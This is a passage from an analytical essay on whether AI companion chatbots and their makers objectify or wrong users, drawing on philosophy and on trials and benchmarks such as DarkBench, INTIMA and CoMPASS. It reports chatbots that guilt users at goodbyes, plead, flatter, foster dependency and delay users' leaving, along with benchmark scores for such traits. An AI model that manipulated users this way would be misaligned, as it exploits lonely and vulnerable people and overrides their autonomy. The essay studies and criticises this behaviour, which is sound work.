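Stear thinks the argument would fail even if Vadas could answer these objections. The alleged harm is that women are no longer *necessarily* persons, but what is necessary depends on what could happen, not on what has happened. If an object used as a woman would be a woman, then the mere possibility of making such an object means that women are not necessarily persons. So neither the first AI girlfriend nor the first pornographic magazine can have caused this harm.

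Saul proposes a more modest connection, in which personification would depend on an objectifying attitude but not cause objectification. On her account, a man personifies an object as a woman when he uses it to perform a function that belongs to women. He can do this only if he already believes that women have functions, such as gratifying men, and in believing this he treats women as instruments.

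Stear replies that a function is different from a capacity. The function of a cocktail umbrella is to decorate a drink. It can also keep the rain off a mouse, but failing to do so would not make it a bad cocktail umbrella. Similarly, a woman can flirt, give comfort and remember a birthday without existing to do any of these things. A man who uses a chatbot for them is using it for things that women can do, which doesn't commit him to any belief about what women are for.

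Stear then tries to repair Saul's argument by taking "a woman's role" to mean the role that patriarchal norms assign to women. But people can recognise such a role without approving of it. Someone might think of a washing machine as doing work that society used to push onto women, and be glad that a machine now does it. Saul's defenders could answer that the typical male user of pornography doesn't view the role so critically. Stear argues that their claim about his attitude would then already amount to the conclusion, and personification would add nothing to the argument.

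Shur makes a similar claim about AI partners. Following Micah Lott and William Hasselberger, who argue that friends must care about each other's well-being, Shur holds that nobody can have a friendship or a romance with a chatbot, because it has no well-being. Some men turn away from the messiness of real relationships to an object that is designed to please them and rarely refuses. Shur concludes that the very idea of an AI girlfriend is objectifying because it "signals a desire to treat women as objects". Even respectful role play would then be implicitly misogynistic.

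Stear's argument suggests that this goes too far. A chess player may enjoy a program that never gloats without wanting human opponents to be like that. Showing that a man wants women to resemble his chatbot would require evidence about him, for example that he complains when his wife is less agreeable than it is. Shur's own view of AI boyfriends also supports this objection. Shur thinks women who use them are more likely to be coping with misogyny than objectifying men. But if the notion of an AI partner were enough to objectify people, an AI boyfriend would objectify men just as an AI girlfriend objectifies women. The difference has to come from users' motives or from the social meanings Jütten describes.

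These arguments don't show that every AI girlfriend is acceptable, and different apps could deserve different verdicts. Stear recommends looking at what a work invites people to imagine and whether it endorses what they imagine. A horror comedy, for example, invites its audience to enjoy imagined violence but ordinarily doesn't recommend violence. Stear leaves open whether merely imagining an oppressive attitude can be wrong, though Stear and Robin Zheng have argued elsewhere that it can. For an AI girlfriend, an assessor could check whether the character ever has plans of her own or turns the user down, and whether the advertising presents her obedience as part of a game or as how women should behave.

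### A defence of fantasy

Koppelman (2013), in *Another Solipsism*, criticises the sexual ideal he finds in Langton's work. Langton discusses Leonard, a gentle young man in Ian McEwan's novel *The Innocent*, who secretly imagines during sex that his German lover, Maria, is a conquered enemy. Langton argues that Leonard treats Maria as a thing, a canvas, and then personifies it as somebody else.

Leonard eventually acts out his fantasy without warning, and both he and Maria come to see this as attempted rape. Koppelman does not defend that, but he thinks Leonard's basic mistake was failing to talk to Maria about what he wanted. Langton, he thinks, seems to assume that there is something wrong with any desire that is not for a particular person. By that standard, it would be wrong to find a stranger on a beach attractive. Heterosexuality and homosexuality would be wrong too, since both involve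 being drawn to certain kinds of body before meeting the people who have them. Because no real lover could meet the standard, Koppelman calls the ideal "a projective fantasy, a kind of solipsism".

Fantasy can also help people be close. Koppelman describes a psychotherapist's patient who could enjoy sex with her husband only while imagining a domineering stranger. She turned out to be unconsciously afraid that her desire would hurt men, and the imaginary stranger was too strong to be hurt. Her marriage improved once she understood this. Koppelman adds that many people never meet a suitable partner, and that it is uncharitable to condemn a sexual act that mistreats nobody if it is the best available to someone at the time.

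This is a good defence of the people who use AI partners, especially those with little prospect of a human one. It is a weaker defence of the companies, because a private daydream involves no company that charges a subscription or messages users who have been away for two days. Koppelman also values fantasy partly as something lovers can tell each other, and people could use an AI partner either to rehearse that conversation or to avoid it.

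Koppelman doubts that users of pornography commonly withdraw from real partners. He notes that a book Langton cites as evidence does not explain how its author chose her 100 interviewees, about two dozen of whom she considered addicts. Stories about people who neglect their spouses for a chatbot warrant the same caution.

### The user's own dignity

Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that the harm lies in how users treat themselves, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect. If someone is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move it without persuading him that the world would be better if he did. By making the demand, you claim authority over him, but you also treat him as someone who can understand the claim and make claims on you. Respect of this kind has to be mutual, so anyone who grants such authority to something that cannot grant it in return is submitting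 to it.

Their example is Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, Caligula wanted to make a consul. Senators who had to take the horse's "advice" seriously would have humiliated themselves, because the horse could not recognise any of their claims. They argue that a chatbot cannot recognise its users' claims either, although it is much better than a horse at appearing to do so.

Van der Rijt and colleagues do not think every use of a chatbot offends against dignity in this way. They see no problem in asking one for the weather in Oslo. Asking for a work schedule that does not neglect one's family is more doubtful, because it presupposes that the chatbot can judge what neglect is. Companion chatbots are the worst case, because users are meant to treat them as friends or lovers. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that companions may relieve loneliness, but they do not count this as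 a defence, because they regard putting one's interests before one's dignity as itself a failure of self-respect.

The best reply is that most of this is pretence. Van der Rijt and colleagues say that thanking a toaster is harmless when it is playful, and that many companion users probably know they are pretending. Someone who obeys a pirate captain in a story gives him no authority outside it, and she can dismiss him by closing the app, which the senators could not do with Incitatus. Van der Rijt and colleagues answer that companies do not always present their products as make-believe, and that even savvy users may sometimes fall for the illusion. That is plausible, but then the offence depends on what a user believes and how the company describes the product, not on the mere act of talking to a chatbot as if it were a person.

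People can also be courteous without submitting. Someone who apologises to a dog for treading on its paw gets no recognition in return, but has not accepted the dog's authority.

The argument is more convincing when a user puts the chatbot's supposed needs before her own. Monti and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Reddit discussions in which some Replika users did this. If the chatbot has no needs, such a user is giving up something real for nothing, and a company that trains its characters to plead encourages her to do so. Evidence that chatbots have feelings would make concern for a companion's needs much less foolish, but it would not fully answer the argument, which depends on whether chatbots can recognise moral claims.

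The user treats herself as inferior, not as a thing, so this is not quite objectification. Van der Rijt and colleagues do not say that the chatbot wrongs her. The company invites or presses her to treat herself this way.

### Care that cannot be returned

Monti and colleagues argue that a companion chatbot dehumanises its users by inviting care that it cannot reciprocate. The three researchers, who work in human-computer interaction, philosophy and law, each kept a journal while using Replika for two weeks in 2023. They wrote down their expectations beforehand, and afterwards they read one another's journal summaries and looked for common themes.

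The chatbots regularly claimed to have feelings. One said it felt it was not good enough for anything, and the researcher using it wrote, "Am I the therapist of the bot or what??" Another researcher was not enjoying the experience, but the indicator showing that Replika was composing a reply was enough to hold their attention. They promised to be down for dinner in a minute and logged off half an hour later.

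Monti and colleagues distinguish three forms of dehumanisation:

- The user offers sincere care and confides her weaknesses to something that has none of its own. They hold that human dignity depends on relationships between people who are all vulnerable, so an exchange in which only one party can be hurt diminishes her.
- Users who grow used to this thin kind of care may come to expect no better, and may treat other people accordingly.
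- Companies and institutions may replace human carers with chatbots, which removes people from care in the literal sense.

The study can illustrate these claims but cannot establish them. Monti and colleagues say that newer or paid versions might behave differently and that their results do not allow broad generalisation. They began with the hypothesis that dehumanisation would be a useful concept here, and they had nothing to compare Replika with. The testers were three academics who spent part of the fortnight checking whether the chatbot would endorse repugnant opinions, so they do not represent lonely customers well. Two weeks is also too short to show whether anyone's expectations of love have changed.

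The most serious objection is that people often confide in things that cannot respond. Many write about their worst days in a diary, and nobody thinks that keeping one is dehumanising. Monti and colleagues could answer that a diary comes with no promise of care, whereas Replika's home page advertised "The AI companion who cares". This is a good answer, but it makes the false promise the problem, not the lack of reciprocity. A product sold as interactive fiction, with no claim that it cares, might escape the charge. Monti and colleagues also concede that Replika could offer self-aware users a relatively safe place to play or to practise relating to people, though they judge that its dehumanising aspects outweigh this.

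If chatbots turned out to have experiences, some reciprocity might be possible, and the argument would lose its main premise. The objection to replacing human carers would remain, since a lonely patient might still want a human visitor.

### Which criteria remain

If the chatbot is a thing, none of the ten criteria applies to how users treat it. The table shows how each criterion applies to a company's treatment of its users, and how it would apply to a user's treatment of a chatbot that had morally relevant experience.

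| Criterion | A company's treatment of its users | A user's treatment of a chatbot with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Survives, because the company has purposes of its own | Applies, and is wrong if the user treats it merely as a tool |
| Denial of autonomy | Survives | Applies only if the chatbot can also decide things for itself |
| Inertness | Mostly lapses, because the company needs active users | Mostly lapses, because users want replies |
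| Fungibility | Survives | Depends on whether the experience belongs to the persona or the model |
| Violability | Needs restating to cover boundaries that users set by words or settings | Applies to whatever the chatbot experiences as an intrusion |
| Ownership | Lapses for the user herself; needs restating to cover what she has confided and helped to create | Applies literally, though owning a pet is not usually wrong |
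| Denial of subjectivity | Needs restating as a test of whether the company treats feelings as reasons | Applies most directly |
| Reduction to body | Lapses for users who only type | Lapses, because a chatbot has no body |
| Reduction to appearance | Lapses for users who only type, but survives where the product uses cameras, photographs or voice | Applies if the user cares only about the avatar or the voice |
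| Silencing | Needs restating as a test of whether the product responds properly to a refusal | Applies only if the chatbot can mean to refuse |

The two criteria about bodies and looks matter more for the women whom personas resemble than for users. Given Stear's criticism, an assessor who applies them to these women needs evidence about a product's content, its advertising or its users' attitudes, not just the existence of an AI girlfriend.

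No criterion covers personification, and a product that encourages it does not by itself objectify anyone. An assessor who thinks a company has misled users into believing that its chatbot cares about them should make that complaint directly. The complaint requires evidence of what the company promised and what users believed, and it can succeed even if the company meets none of the ten criteria.

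## Consent, equality and benefit: reaching a verdict

Meeting a criterion for objectification does not settle whether a company wrongs its users. Nussbaum writes that in objectification "context is everything", meaning that whether a case is objectionable or benign usually depends on the relationship as a whole. She takes her conditions for benign objectification from the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, who suggested that objectification may be less troubling given "equality, respect and consent".

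### Lawrence's lovers

Nussbaum's main example of benign objectification comes from D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. When Connie Chatterley and the gamekeeper Mellors make love, each identifies the other with the sexual organs, and both give up self-control and, for a while, their inner life of conscious thought. Formally, this involves denial of autonomy and of subjectivity, and some fungibility. Nussbaum still finds the scene loving and even liberating, because neither uses the other as a tool, they surrender equally, and they respect each other as rough social equals. During the rest of the affair, Mellors treats Connie as a person with ends of her own, which nobody else in the novel does.

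A chatbot company cannot claim all of this for itself, because it uses its users and surrenders nothing in return when they confide in its product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the example more loosely, as two people who treat each other as tools for pleasure but generally regard each other as more than that. A company could meet that standard. But Nussbaum herself describes a "complete absence of instrumentalization", so the better precedent for a business is her example of using a lover's stomach as a pillow, which is a case of acceptable use.

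Power is part of the context too. In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, Molly Bloom thinks of her lover Boylan as a collection of outsized body parts and never wonders what he feels. Nussbaum is lenient with her because Molly has little power and knows that Boylan sees her in much the same way. Nussbaum suggests that the same thoughts might seem less fair if Boylan had them about Molly. By the same reasoning, a user does the company no wrong by regarding her app only as a source of compliments, but the company, which has more power, may wrong her by regarding her only as a number of sessions.

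Halwani would say that Connie and Mellors do not objectify each other, so there is nothing to excuse. The encyclopedia also reports Papadaki's political worry that the fight against harmful objectification may suffer if the word no longer implies that something is wrong. This is a good reason to use the word carefully in public. If a regulator announces that an app "objectifies its users", people will hear an accusation, whatever Nussbaum meant by the term.

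The dispute makes less difference to the assessment itself, because both views require someone to find out whether users agreed, what power they have and what they get out of the product. Halwani's followers would do this before using the word "objectification", and Nussbaum's would do it afterwards. Nussbaum's order has the practical advantage of recording which criteria a harmless product meets, and so what could become wrong if the company changed its terms or its owner.

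### What users agree to

Scott Anderson, in *Objectification: A 21st Century Reassessment*, sets out a standard picture of consent in which everyone has a right not to be treated as a mere object but can waive it, as people waive the right not to be touched when they sit in a barber's chair. Anderson rejects the simpler idea that objectification is acceptable if the person enjoys it, because then nobody could tell in advance whether an act was permissible. A company that defends a feature by citing the high ratings it later received relies on that simpler idea.

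Anderson also thinks that consent alone is too weak a test. One person may agree to be objectified because she wants to be, while another may agree only because she has no better way to get something else, such as money. The second person may be better off for agreeing, but her consent reflects a weak position. MacKinnon puts it more harshly, writing that in pornography "money is the medium of force and provides the cover of consent".

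With companion apps, the user is the one who pays, and she may lack company rather than money. Suppose one user asks for a sneering pirate captain because she enjoys being sneered at, and another puts up with a character that acts hurt when she says goodbye because nobody else answers at two in the morning. Both accepted the same terms of service. The second user's consent still counts for something, since she would consider herself worse off without the app. But it is poor evidence that she accepts the character's hurt reactions, because they came with company she needed. For each feature, an assessor can ask whether users would keep it if they could have the rest of the app without it.

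People can consent only to what they know about. A user who sees advertisements may still not know how the company selects its chatbot's replies, and cannot learn this from a promise to "improve your experience". Some participants in Yun and colleagues' experiment stopped enjoying their chatbot once they saw its instructions, so such information evidently affects whether people want the product.

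Users may also be mistaken about the character. In *All too human?*, Shevlin distinguishes "ironic" anthropomorphism, in which people attribute feelings to a machine as part of a game, from the sincere kind. Someone who sincerely believes that her companion returns her love has not agreed to the arrangement she is actually in. Shevlin thinks many Replika users' reports are best read as sincere, but acknowledges that the line is blurred and the data are limited.

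### Whether attachment undermines later consent

A user who has spent a month with a companion knows it far better than she did on the first day, so her later consent ought to be worth more. But by then the product may have changed what she wants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with a technique that makes a single trait of a language model stronger or weaker. They found a direction *v* in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, through warmth, humour, professed feelings and the like. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

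new activity = old activity + *λv*

At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 its replies do the most to encourage a bond with the user, and at −1 they are cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks, and each participant talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly varied whether people talked about emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

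People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap in attachment widened, however. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than among users of the cold ones, even as their sense that the chatbot understood them declined faster. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to how keen they were to seek AI companionship a month later.

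The researchers describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction. The effects are modest. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and some sadness at that point is reasonable. A changed desire also doesn't invalidate consent in itself. A month of violin lessons changes what a pupil wants too, but the pupil ends up able to play. If people want something more while enjoying it less, and gain nothing measurable in wellbeing, their continued use is weak evidence that they approve of it. The loyalty of a company's longest-standing customers is therefore not enough to prove consent.

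### Children and teenagers

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion. Although an adult can waive her right not to be treated as a thing, a child can hardly do so, for the same reason that she cannot sign for a loan.

Nussbaum's point about parents implies that a child's lack of autonomy gives adults more to decide on her behalf but no additional right to profit from her. Using children is therefore not less wrong because they have less autonomy to deny. A parent can accept some risk for the child's own good, as with swimming lessons. It is much less clear that a parent can permit an advertiser to keep the child online longer in the evening.

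A companion for minors therefore has to be justified by what it does for them, and the main trials provide little evidence on this because they recruited adults. Minors also differ from one another. A seventeen-year-old who writes stories with a chatbot may understand the arrangement better than many adults do, while a nine-year-old may take a character's affection at face value. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised even adults' belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100, and there is no obvious reason to expect children to be harder to persuade.

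### Who can change or end the relationship

Kant thought that people could use each other sexually without degradation only in marriage, where the law binds both spouses on equal terms. MacKinnon and Dworkin regard marriage as one of the institutions that made men and women unequal. But all three assume that some institution, not just good intentions, has to keep the stronger party from exploiting its position.

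Either a chatbot user or the company can end the relationship at any time. If she leaves, the company loses a tiny part of its revenue, but if the company ends it, she may lose someone she talks to every day. After Replika removed erotic role-play, one of the users Shevlin quotes said it was "like they basically lobotomized my Replika". The company also has a record of what she said on her worst nights, while she knows almost nothing about the company.

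Equality is more realistically judged by whether the weaker party can hold the stronger one to its terms than by whether they have equal power, a standard that would make it impossible to deal fairly with a bank. An assessor would look at whether the company has to give notice before it alters a character, whether it can rewrite the contract overnight, and what a user can take with her if she leaves. Competition protects her less than it protects a bank's customers, who can move their savings to another bank, because she may lose a character that runs on one company's model if she switches to another.

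### Whether the rest of the product serves the user

A product feature, like the remark about sending pictures to an interview, can be kind or belittling depending on the relationship around it. Suppose two apps each send a user the message "I've been wondering how the exam went." One sent nothing during exam week because she had asked it not to, and when she says she is going out to celebrate, its character briefly congratulates her. The other sent eleven messages that week, and its character suggests that she celebrate by staying in with it. An assessor needs to see the whole week to judge the message.

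This condition overlaps with the test for mere use, but it also requires the product to help the user with what she is trying to do. A company could observe every limit and still sell something useless, so the verdict depends partly on whether companion chatbots benefit their users.

### The case for companions

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. One described waking at night unsure whether an asthma attack or an anxiety attack was starting, at an hour when no friend or therapist would pick up. Another went over the same worry with a companion until it faded, having decided that friends had heard it often enough. An autistic participant who worried about oversharing said, "I can be really, fully myself." For one participant, the chatbot's attention mattered more because their father,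 the only person who had ever really understood them, had died.

Nobody in these accounts sounds fooled, and not everyone grew steadily more dependent. Some participants used their companion more over time, some settled into a routine and some drifted away. Eom and Renner recruited on Reddit forums devoted to AI companions, where satisfied users are probably easier to find, but the accounts show what people would lose under a blanket ban.

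Replika's chief executive and investors likewise told De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues that people use the app because they are lonely and that it helps (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). The app's advertising promised "to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". The claim that it cares is hard to defend, but the researchers tested whether users feel heard.

In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after. Some of the chatbot users were told that it was a person, and the table includes only those of them who believed it.

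| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a stranger did. The groups were small, partly because about half the recruits failed a confusingly worded check, but the results held when the researchers included those recruits. People who knew they were talking to a machine also felt less lonely, so a company does not have to deceive its users to comfort them.

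A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why companion chatbots reduce loneliness, using three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that could do only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion did not reduce it. Users of the companion rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for users of the assistant, and feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did. People rated their loneliness and how heard they felt after the same conversation, so the analysis cannot rule out that feeling less lonely made them feel heard.

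### Weeks and months

Talking to a companion chatbot may relieve loneliness for a while without making someone less lonely in general. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each session. But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in a control group that only answered the questions. After the first day, the drops during sessions were similar in size, which looks more like relief that users have to renew each day than a lasting cure.

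Trials that measure people after several weeks find less benefit. Thomas's 404 Media article *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which students exchanged messages every day for two weeks. Those who wrote to a randomly chosen student became about 9% less lonely, compared with about 2% for those who wrote to a chatbot and for students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

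*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Participants did not get hooked on it either, since four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Kirk and colleagues found no benefit from relationship-seeking after a month, with differences of 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health. People who discussed their feelings ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had a single conversation suggests that talking about feelings did no damage and talking about politics helped a little, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups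 in this comparison.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day. The kind of use the researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether participants would have been better off without it.

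On average, then, a companion chatbot makes people feel better for an evening but changes little about how they feel after a month. Most television has the same effect, so this is not a serious fault.

### Heavy and isolated users

An average effect near zero can hide large benefits to some users and harm to others. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who chose to use ChatGPT most were lonelier, saw less of other people and showed more signs of emotional dependence. Fang has warned against concluding that heavy use was the cause, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate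 share of the emotional ones. A random sample of conversations might include very few of these users.

Kirk and colleagues have stronger evidence about cause because they assigned the chatbots at random. About 23% of participants fitted a "dependency" profile, in which sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month while enjoyment fell. The profile is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person fitted it. Among people who had such a chatbot and also discussed their feelings with it, there was one additional case for every 11. If that rate held in a companion app with 100,000 users, about 9,000 of them would fit the profile because of how the product behaved and what it invited them to talk about, while the average user's wellbeing did not change.

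In the longest study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more at the follow-up. Those who were still heavily involved spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The links are weak, and the indirect association between intensive use and wellbeing, through time with other people, was −0.02 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so people may have turned to the app because their friends had moved away.

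The makers' case should be strongest for isolated users. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey, people with few close contacts were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. They also had lower wellbeing, and the researchers found no evidence that companionship from the app weakened the link between having few close contacts and lower wellbeing. The survey cannot show how these people would have felt without the app, but it gives a company reason to check how its loneliest users are doing before it advertises the app as a remedy for loneliness.

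### Verdicts on three products

The three products below are invented. The table gives the facts that an assessor would want to know about each.

| | Paid companion | Free companion | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | A flat monthly fee | Advertising, paid by the view | Subscriptions from a minority of users |
| Response to a goodbye | It says goodnight | It hints at one more thing to say, a line the company chose because it delayed people longest | It says goodbye |
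| What users know | How the company selects replies | That the app shows advertisements | That the company learns from their ratings |
| Changes to the character | Two months' notice | At any time, without notice | A new version every few months, announced on the day |
| Who may use it | Adults | Anyone over 13 | Anyone over 13 |
| What the company measures | How its heaviest users are doing, twice a year | Time spent and return visits | Ratings of single replies |

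The paid companion meets the criteria of instrumentality and fungibility, since the company wants the fee and any subscriber's money will do. On these facts, the company does not wrong its users, because they know what they are buying, it cannot change the companion's character without warning, and they can easily leave. Nussbaum could call this benign objectification, and Halwani would say it is not objectification at all. This verdict could change, because a flat fee rewards the company for keeping people attached, and some of them may renew out of the kind of wanting that Kirk and colleagues describe. If the half-yearly checks showed that heavy users had stopped seeing their friends, and the company did nothing, it would be wronging them even if it had changed no features.

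The company wrongs users of its free companion by giving it a farewell line chosen to delay their leaving. This is mere use and a denial of autonomy. Users' consent does not cover the line, because they do not know why it is there and could have everything they value in the app without it. Showing them advertisements does not wrong them, since people have long accepted advertisements in exchange for free television.

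The company's best defence is that the extra minutes pay for a free service, without which people who cannot afford the paid companion would have nothing. The user who is awake at two in the morning may well be one of them. But the conversation is what comforts her, and there is no evidence in the trials that she gains anything from a delayed goodbye. If the company needs more revenue per user, it can show more advertisements and say so. It does not have even the appearance of consent from thirteen-year-olds, so the wrong to them is worse. The verdict applies to the farewell line and to the company's failure to find out what happens to its users after they log off, and does not imply that a free companion is wrong as such.

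The general assistant is the hardest to judge. Its makers ask users what they like and act on the answers, which is a way of respecting them. But people rate single replies, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that first impressions overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later. Training on such ratings can also produce flattery, and it can unintentionally turn an assistant into a companion, which someone who came for help with a tax return never agreed to. When the researchers scored 100 models on the same scale, the median model from 2025 scored *λ* = 0.28, not far below the setting of 0.5 at which people became most attached.

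The evidence does not show that the assistant's makers objectify anyone, because nothing suggests that they know of any harm and keep the popular version anyway. But they could keep a verdict of "not shown" by never looking for harm, so the assessor should set a deadline for revisiting it. The effects in Kirk and colleagues' trial appeared within four weeks, and a company that releases a new version every few months has time to run a test that long before the next release.

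## What to change: design choices, tests and rules

The maker of the free companion could delete its farewell line in an afternoon, but a notification the next morning might recover the lost usage time. A useful requirement should therefore specify both a design change and an observable result that would show the change had worked. The table omits inertness and reduction to body, which seldom apply to chatbot users.

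| Criterion | Design choice that meets it | Change that would remove it | Sign that the change worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | The company chooses between versions by minutes and return visits alone | It also asks users about regret, and rejects any version above a fixed limit | Its records show a version that won on minutes and never went out |
| Denial of autonomy | The character argues with a goodbye | The character accepts the first goodbye | Users close the app within seconds of saying goodbye, and no message follows them that night |
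| Fungibility | The company judges an update by its effect on the average user | It looks separately at the users who fared worst | Staff can say what happened to those users and what they did about it |
| Violability | Sexual messages resume the day after a user says "stop" | A boundary lasts until the user lifts it | Test accounts that set the boundary receive no advances for a month |
| Ownership | Users pay to read the app's memories of them, and the company rewrites characters overnight | Users can read, export and delete memories free, and get notice before a character changes | A tester exports a year of memories without paying, and users hear of the next change before it happens |
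| Denial of subjectivity | The company tracks moods only to predict use | A rise in distress stops a release even if use is growing | The company has stopped such a release, or distress among heavy users has fallen |
| Reduction to appearance (apps with photographs or video) | The character keeps asking for pictures | It asks only when the user's request needs one | Users who never send a picture get equally attentive replies |
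| Silencing | A typed refusal has no effect, though a menu setting would | The app treats the refusal as a change of setting | After a user types "just friends", the menu shows "friend" |

Regret is easy to measure, but a company has to ask enough people. If 20% of 400 randomly chosen users say the next morning that they regret the time they spent on the app, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is too wide to enforce a limit of 20%. With 2,500 users, the margin falls to about 1.6 points. The sample should include people who have stopped using the app, since they may regret it most.

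A requirement to give users notice before a change needs an exception for urgent safety problems. A company that finds its characters sending sexual messages to children should not wait two months to stop them. It can act at once and explain the change the same day. Replika failed to give a same-day explanation for its change in February 2023.

### How benchmarks score a reply

Outsiders can test what a company's chatbot writes, even though they cannot see the company's records. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Each of its 660 prompts is meant to elicit one of six dark patterns. The researchers wrote some of the prompts and had language models write the rest in the same style. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of those models then judged whether each reply showed the pattern its prompt targeted.

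The judges found "user retention" in 77% of the relevant replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. They found sycophancy in only 13%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

The label "user retention" is also misleading. Kran and colleagues define it as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, and they did not measure whether anyone stayed longer. A companion could therefore fail this test for giving customers the friendship they had paid for, while a cold one could pass even if it sent ten notifications a day.

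Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, concentrated on companionship. They read Reddit posts in which people described their relationships with chatbots, drew up a list of behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and turned 31 of these into 368 prompts. Another model, Qwen-3, then rated each reply low, medium or high on two kinds of trait:

- Four traits reinforce companionship: agreeing too readily, expressing human feelings, encouraging the user to stay, and presenting the chatbot as better than people.
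- Four traits maintain boundaries: suggesting human company, admitting that it is no substitute for a professional, mentioning its limits as a program, and declining to act as a person.

All four of the tested models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or lover, but it and Google's Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries with users who described loneliness, grief or mental illness. When one user wrote that the conversations had been a lifesaver during anxiety and depression, Microsoft's Phi-4 suggested also seeing a mental health professional, while Claude offered reassurance.

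Kaffee and colleagues are most concerned that the models' boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. All four models were able to set boundaries, since they explained their limits when users claimed that the models were growing or learning. But a reply can set a boundary and still be unkind. Someone whose father died that morning may need comfort first and a reminder that she is talking to software later, if at all. The scores measure what a reply contains, so an assessor still has to decide whether it was right for that user.

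A model's judgement of another model also needs checking. *CompanionBench* (2026) warns that a single score for warmth rewards the sycophancy a good companion should resist, and that judges may favour models from their own family. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the INTIMA ratings with three judges instead of one. Each judge chose a different label in only about 1.6% of cases, but this figure excludes cases where two judges agreed and the third did not.

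### What single replies miss

"I'm always here for you" may be a harmless thing to write once. It is more worrying as the tenth such reply to someone who has stopped calling her friends. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, tested how models respond as a user's attachment grows. Their method had four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 played one of four users, such as a recently widowed retiree looking for something to do, and opened with an ordinary request.
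2. In some conversations, the simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, depended on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the user did none of these.
3. Each conversation ran for up to 12 exchanges. The simulated user could stop early if the chatbot refused firmly enough, or if it accepted so much that nothing remained to escalate.
4. Two judges scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for maintaining a boundary, through 1 for neutral, to 3 for active encouragement. One signal covers emotion that the user did not ask for, including distress when a session ends.

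The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. The table gives the first judge's average scores, including the control conversations.

| Model | Treating the chatbot as human | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
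| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
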